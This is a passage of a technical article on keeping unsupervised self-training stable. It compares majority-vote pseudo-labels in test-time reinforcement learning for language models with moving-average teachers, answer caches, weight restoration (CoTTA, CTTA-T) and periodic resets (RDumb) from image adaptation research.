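The best run without lag lasted about three times as many steps as the longest run with a moving teacher and covered more questions, about 64,000 compared with 42,000, counting repeats. The models and settings differed, so this does not show that lag is useless, but careful tuning can keep a run stable for 330 steps without any teacher.

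Supplying true answers for some questions does not guarantee stability either. Wang and colleagues did this for a random 20% of questions and used majority votes for the rest, and training still collapsed. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 35.5%, no better than the 36.5% from votes alone. Its average rose to 43.6% when they trained a small classifier to pick the questions where a true answer would change the update most, supplied true answers for those, and dropped other doubtful questions. Training with all the true answers reached 44.6%. Which errors are corrected seems to matter more than simply having some correct labels.

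### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two reasons a voted label can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, which the paper calls population-majority bias. Or the most probable answer may be right but lose the vote by chance, because the model generated only a limited number of rollouts.

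For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let S be the probability that the sampled vote goes against the most probable answer. The probability of a wrong label is then

B + (1 − 2B) S

With 25 votes, S is about 0.15 whether each attempt has a 0.6 or a 0.4 probability of being right. At 0.6, chance causes all the wrong labels, but at 0.4 it causes all the correct ones. More rollouts reduce S towards zero and leave B unchanged.

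At the start of training, the teacher and student are the same model, so lag does not correct either kind of error. Later, lag only delays changes in which answer leads. Taking more votes from the teacher reduces chance errors, but using an older teacher does not.

The paper follows one collapse in detail, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 without their answers. Almost all of its labels were wrong from the start. The share of rollouts that agreed with the majority still rose steadily towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

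This happened on a dataset of the size that was safe for He and colleagues. The starting model seems to make the difference:

| Model | AIME 2025 accuracy before training | After majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% | 15.2% |

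Both models that started below 1% collapsed under all four methods compared. This supports He and colleagues' emphasis on the starting model, although 30 problems measure ability only roughly, and solving just one of them every time gives a score of 3.3%.

The two papers may also describe different kinds of failure. On the 32 questions with wrong majorities, He and colleagues' model also ended with no correct labels, but they counted the run as a success because accuracy on other problems rose. The AIME 2025 run tested the model on its own training problems, so an accuracy of zero could mean that the model learned a separate wrong answer to each problem. That might hurt its accuracy on other problems less than a habit of answering 1 to everything.

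### A cache of unanimous answers

The same paper adds a safeguard against forgetting. The first time all 32 rollouts for a question agree, the training program stores them. If a later vote on that question produces a different answer, the program ignores the new vote and trains the model to reproduce the stored rollouts.

For example, suppose every rollout for a question gives the answer 12 early in training, but the policy later begins to answer 1. Once every rollout gives 1, a reward based on a stored label could not reverse the change, but training directly on the stored solutions still makes 12 more likely. The cache can therefore move a model away from a unanimous wrong answer, as long as the earlier unanimous answer was right.

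Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on the 500 problems of MATH500, reached 58.4% with the cache and 56.3% without it. Without the cache, the labels gradually became less accurate. A two-point gain in one comparison is modest, but the difference in label accuracy is what one would expect if the cache protects against forgetting.

The cache does not fix wrong majorities. If a question's rollouts first agree on a wrong answer, the program stores that answer and keeps it despite later corrections. The full method also collapsed on AIME 2025 with the two weakest models. In those runs, growing agreement would have filled the cache with wrong answers.

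Another part of the method counteracts lag. It chooses the label by adding up how much the latest update raised each rollout's log-probability, which favours answers the policy is already moving towards. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this rule scored 73.3% on MATH500, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary vote. Faster labels can evidently help in a stable run, though such a rule could also speed up a harmful drift.

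### Restoring the original weights

Image classifiers that adapt after deployment face a similar problem over longer periods. A camera may record fog, then snow, then darkness, with no one to label the new images. The classifier trains on its own predictions as the conditions change, and its errors can accumulate.

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, which combines two safeguards. To reduce the accumulation of errors, CoTTA takes its target predictions from a moving-average teacher. When the original model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of that image, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). To preserve the original model's knowledge, CoTTA also resets a small, randomly chosen part of the student's weights to their original values during adaptation.

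Restoration does something that lag cannot do. In an ordinary moving average with constant α below 1, the share of the starting weights shrinks towards zero. If each teacher weight also has a probability r of returning to its starting value after every update, their share settles at

r / (1 − α + α r)

The table gives this permanent share.

| α | r = 0 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0% | 9% | 50% |
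| 0.999 | 0% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even rare restoration keeps a slow teacher close to the original model indefinitely. *CTTA-T* (2025), a method for adapting text-understanding models, restores the teacher in this way but not the student, to avoid disturbing the weights that make the predictions.

The two-answer model can roughly estimate the effect of restoration if the restored weights count as a share of the teacher's answers, an extension that does not come from any of these papers. With α = 0.999 and r = 0.001, a student whose starting model is wrong 45% of the time settles at 9% error, and one whose starting model is wrong 55% of the time settles at 91%. Without restoration, the errors would reach 0% and 100%, and with a fixed teacher they would stop at 39% and 61%. Restoration limits both improvement and damage, but less than a fixed teacher does.

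Restoring the teacher also removes some of the collapsed states. If the starting model was wrong 45% of the time and the teacher and student later became wrong every time, the restored teacher would gradually return to the right answer, and the student would follow.

In majority-vote training, this recovery would work only if the student still sometimes wrote the right answer, since a unanimous group of rollouts gives it no training signal. Restoring the student's weights, as CoTTA does, might be more useful there, because that could bring some of the old answers back into the rollouts.

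### Periodic resets

*RDumb* (2023) tests a simpler approach over long streams of images. It resets the whole model to its original state at regular intervals, which limits how long errors can build up. In the two-answer model with α = 0.99, if the teacher and student both start out wrong 51% of the time, then after 100 steps the teacher would be wrong about 52.5% of the time and the student about 55%. A reset at that point would return both to 51%.

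Such resets help, which raises doubts about whether moving averages are a complete remedy. According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), CoTTA was the only method compared in *RDumb* that had a moving-average teacher. The 2026 paper studies several newer methods with such teachers, which in theory should solve the problem, and reports that adaptation still goes wrong over long runs. It also extends the finding beyond artificial corruptions such as noise and blur to other image changes, including different artistic styles.

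Each reset discards useful adaptation along with the errors. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* shows large drops in accuracy immediately after resets and notes that one fixed interval between them is unlikely to suit every case. Its own method performs about as well as *RDumb* and doesn't require choosing an interval.

Other methods try to keep errors out of the teacher. One that the survey describes, RMT, does this by filtering out unreliable samples. When the labels come from majority votes, filtering by agreement would be risky late in training, because a collapsed model's answers all agree.

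### From image streams to language models

The image results are evidence that a moving average is not enough to let a model train indefinitely on its own labels. They do not show how soon a language model with a lagging teacher would fail, because the two settings differ. The image classifier must adapt to a changing stream of images while it makes predictions, whereas a mathematics dataset stays the same, and training on one problem can improve the answers to others.

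The purpose of training also differs. A deployed classifier has to make good predictions throughout the stream, and it can lose its adaptation to fog once the fog has gone. Reinforcement learning on mathematics is supposed to produce a better final model. A full reset every 300 steps would limit that model to 300 steps of accumulated learning, however long the run lasted. Resets would better suit a model that adapts separately to each small set of test questions than one trained continuously.

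Partial restoration is easier to transfer because it preserves some of what the model has learned. *CTTA-T* applies it to language, but for text understanding rather than long mathematical solutions. Co-rewarding-II has no equivalent mechanism.

Comparing the longer constant-decay run suggested for Co-rewarding-II with a second run that adds restoration could test whether restoration helps. If both runs stayed accurate, lag alone would have been enough over that period. If only the run with restoration did, its permanent link to the starting model would be the more likely reason.
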